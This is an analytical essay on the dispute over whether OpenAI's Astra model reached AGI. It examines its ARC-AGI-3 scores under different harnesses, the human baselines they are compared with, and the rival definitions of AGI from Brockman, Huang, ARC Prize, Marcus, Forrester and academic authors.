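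ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI objected to how its earlier model had to play. The software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. A person playing this way would forget her plan after each move and have to reconstruct it from what she had written down.

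The people in San Francisco had no notepad, but they remembered what they had been thinking, so the adapter seems closer to the conditions they played under. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if the company hadn't developed them for this test and any customer could use them.

Some harnesses, however, are built for particular games. Researchers at Duke University wrote one that raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The 97.1% score partly reflects the researchers' own intelligence.

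The 99.9% figure is more useful to someone who wants to know what Astra can do in a finished product, but it can't show how far Astra has advanced beyond models tested without the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in less than two months, going by when the two scores appeared.

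OpenAI's announcement reports the best score from any effort level. This makes little difference here because the six adapter runs average 98.3%, but each person in the human study got only one attempt at a game.

### Better than the median finisher

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described this as "effectively reaching human parity". By the foundation's measure, the result exceeds parity, because the baseline is the median of the people who completed a level. If only two people completed a level, the slower one is the baseline, and both may be unusually good at such games.

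Astra has therefore outperformed a group well above the typical participant, at least on difficult levels. The result doesn't show that it beats the best human player. ARC Prize previously used the second-best player as the baseline, but one lucky choice could let a person finish a level in very few moves. Revising the scoring raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so it doesn't explain Astra's success.

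People are still much cheaper. One person's attempt at a game cost ARC Prize about $12.78 before bonuses, so ten people could have tried each game for about $128. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, and its 62.7% run cost about $475 per game. The benchmark score counts only moves, so it leaves out this difference in cost, which would matter to a company deciding whom to employ.

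Astra learned the games far more efficiently than the average person when it could use its own memory features. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7%, which is above OpenAI's estimate for the average person but well below the median of those who finished. A journalist could accurately report that score as "AI beats humans" or "AI still trails humans", depending on which group of humans is used for comparison.

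### "AGI has arrived"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters on launch day that he thought the company had reached AGI, but left readers to decide. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

It isn't clear which humans Huang had in mind. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says he was using OpenAI's definition, "systems generally smarter than humans", but the AGI Society says he didn't specify one. Even that phrase could refer to the average human or the smartest one, and it is looser than the wording of OpenAI's charter.

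In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, given before Astra's launch, Brockman praised Turing for replacing a vague question about intelligence with a conversational test against one human. But he also said he was drawn to AI by the thought of a machine that could solve problems no person had ever solved. A machine could achieve the first of these very different goals by passing for a teenager, as GPT-4.5 did.

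Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was less cautious. He wrote on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived", but did not define AGI. He congratulated OpenAI and said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data center in Abilene, Texas, who had called the city "the birthplace of AGI".

Huang had also said in March that AGI had already been achieved, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026). If he was right, AGI existed before Astra arrived in September. The standard under discussion in March was an AI that could build a company worth $1 billion. Very few people have ever done this, but it is only one kind of achievement, and a narrow trading program might also manage it.

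Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and expected to sell it many more chips. Huang may still be right, but these interests are a reason to want evidence beyond his word. Investors seem to have treated the announcement as unimportant, and Roytburg (2026) set out to explain why in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He was concerned about whether people could keep such systems under control, which doesn't depend on whether anyone calls them AGI.

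### ARC Prize's caution and the AGI Society's review

ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. It now explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, said the evidence was still lacking.

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Failing at easy games would show that a system falls short of this, but succeeding at them leaves all the other skills untested. When the foundation published its data on human players, it wrote that we did not yet have AGI and called the data "the receipt". Six months later the gap had closed, and it still did not accept that AGI had arrived. Both positions are consistent with its definition, although some readers may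 suspect it of changing its standard.

The definition is ambiguous, though. "Any skill a human can" acquire might mean any skill that one individual could learn, or any skill that at least one person could. Many people can learn to drive a car, but few could become a concert violinist however long they practiced. On the broader reading, the machine must be able to learn whatever the most talented people in each field can.

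The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had tried Astra on several of the proposed abilities. The tests on its list also compare machines with different people:

- Turing's imitation game uses one human player.
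- Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which most adults can do.
- Nils Nilsson's employment test asks how many human jobs a machine could do acceptably, so its standard is the people who do them.

Astra would need a robot body for the coffee test. Its scores for office work are strong but uneven. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without scores for people on the same tasks, we can't tell from these figures whether Astra is better or worse than an office worker.

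The review also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. OpenAI announced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra only translated the proof into a formal language and checked it. Crediting Astra with the discovery would combine two systems into one, much as the composite expert combines many people.

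### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus's complaint about the missing definition is justified.

For his own standard, Marcus referred to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had agreed on for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. Success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks fall roughly into three groups according to which people can do them:

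| People who can do them | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Many ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; do much the same with a new novel; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Skilled professionals | Write an accurate short biography; write a sound legal brief; produce more than 10,000 lines of reliable code; translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |
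| A handful of people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize |

The first two groups contain only seven tasks, so a machine that needs eight must also succeed at one from the last group. It would have to follow a film like an ordinary viewer, practice law and program like a professional, and equal one of the world's best writers or scientists, which probably no living person could do.

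This is a reasonable test for a bet, because Marcus and Brundage had to find tasks that would still be difficult three years later, but it is too demanding for judging whether a machine matches one person. Forrester, a research company, points out that Marcus also helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. Marcus could have replied to Huang more directly by asking OpenAI for Astra's score on that definition's ten abilities.

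Forrester concluded that AGI had arrived but was "just barely competent". It had published its criteria in August 2025, so it could not have fitted them to Astra. They require software that learns new skills, collaborates and builds its own tools. At the lowest stage, the software works under close supervision in a specific domain. That is roughly what an employer expects from a new trainee, and much less than OpenAI's charter requires. Forrester admits that Astra lost what it had learned in the games at the end of each run, and that it is weak at collaborating.

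### Earlier claims that AGI was already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the claim before Huang and Brockman did, in the magazine *Noema* in October 2023, when GPT-4 was the best public model. They compared the models of the time with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could in principle do what later computers do.

Agüera y Arcas told Musser in September 2026 that the first large language models were general even though they could barely express themselves. He separates generality from the level of intelligence, much as Morris and colleagues separate breadth from depth. On this view, a general machine has to respond to an open-ended range of requests, but it can do so worse than a typical adult.

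This definition is close to what the word "general" means, and it avoids the argument about which humans to use as the baseline. But employers and governments would learn very little from it, because a system that attempted every task and failed at most of them would count as an AGI even though it would not replace any workers.

Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already had human-level intelligence. They compared AI with individual people, arguing that an AGI need not be perfect, know everything or work as a brain does, because no person meets these requirements and we still consider people generally intelligent. Their evidence included GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test.

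Before the argument over Astra began, Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accusing them of changing the historical meaning of AGI and of confusing performance on individual, often familiar tasks with intelligence as a whole. Chen and colleagues are right that we shouldn't require more of a machine than of any person. But a person who passes a law exam can usually also notice that a client is lying and remember the case next week, and a machine that passes it may be unable to do either.

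ARC-AGI-3 partly answers this objection, because its games were new to Astra and the score rewards learning them quickly. The score doesn't show whether Astra would learn equally well in an office or a hospital, where it couldn't start over after a mistake.

| Position | Has AGI arrived? | Which humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Yes | None in particular |
| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Yes | An individual person |
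| Brockman, September 2026 | He personally thinks so | Not clear |
| Huang, September 2026 | Yes | Not stated |
| Forrester, September 2026 | Yes, barely | None stated, but close to a supervised trainee |
| ARC Prize, September 2026 | Not shown | "A human", learning any skill |
| Marcus, September 2026 | No | Ordinary adults, professionals and prizewinners together |

Astra's launch had not settled the argument by early October. In that month's Cybernews poll, fewer than a quarter of the researchers thought AI already matched a well-trained human.

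### What the public hears

Huang's post had more than 10 million views by the following morning, according to The Next Web. It contained no benchmark score, definition or mention of the two harnesses. Readers who looked for the evidence would often have found the mismatched comparison between 99.9% and 7.8%.

A survey from before Astra suggests that about two-thirds of American adults who used language models already thought the models were at least as smart as they were. Elon University in North Carolina ran the survey in January 2025, and the human baseline was a single person, the user answering the question. Of these users, 49% said the model was smarter than they were, including 26% who said it was a lot smarter. Another 18% rated it about as smart as themselves.

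This doesn't mean that two-thirds believed AGI existed. Someone may think a chatbot is smarter than she is because it knows more history, but still not trust it to book a holiday. The sample also left out people who didn't use language models, who may have had a lower opinion of them.

Other people may connect AGI with consciousness. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that some who use the term now mean a machine with a soul. In a 2023 national survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, one in five American adults said that some AI systems were already sentient, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The answers don't show whether those supporters would ban a machine that outperforms an average adult or only one that outperforms everybody. Some machines already outperformed the average adult on some tests.

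Neither result measures what people now mean by "AGI". Researchers could ask people which of these machines qualify: one that does ordinary mental tasks as well as a typical adult, one that matches a specialist in every field, and one that can do what all of humanity can. They could also show half the participants the headline "AI beats the average person at new games" and the other half "AI falls short of people who finish new games", both based on Astra's 62.7%, then ask whether AGI exists. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure how much the choice of human baseline influences public opinion.
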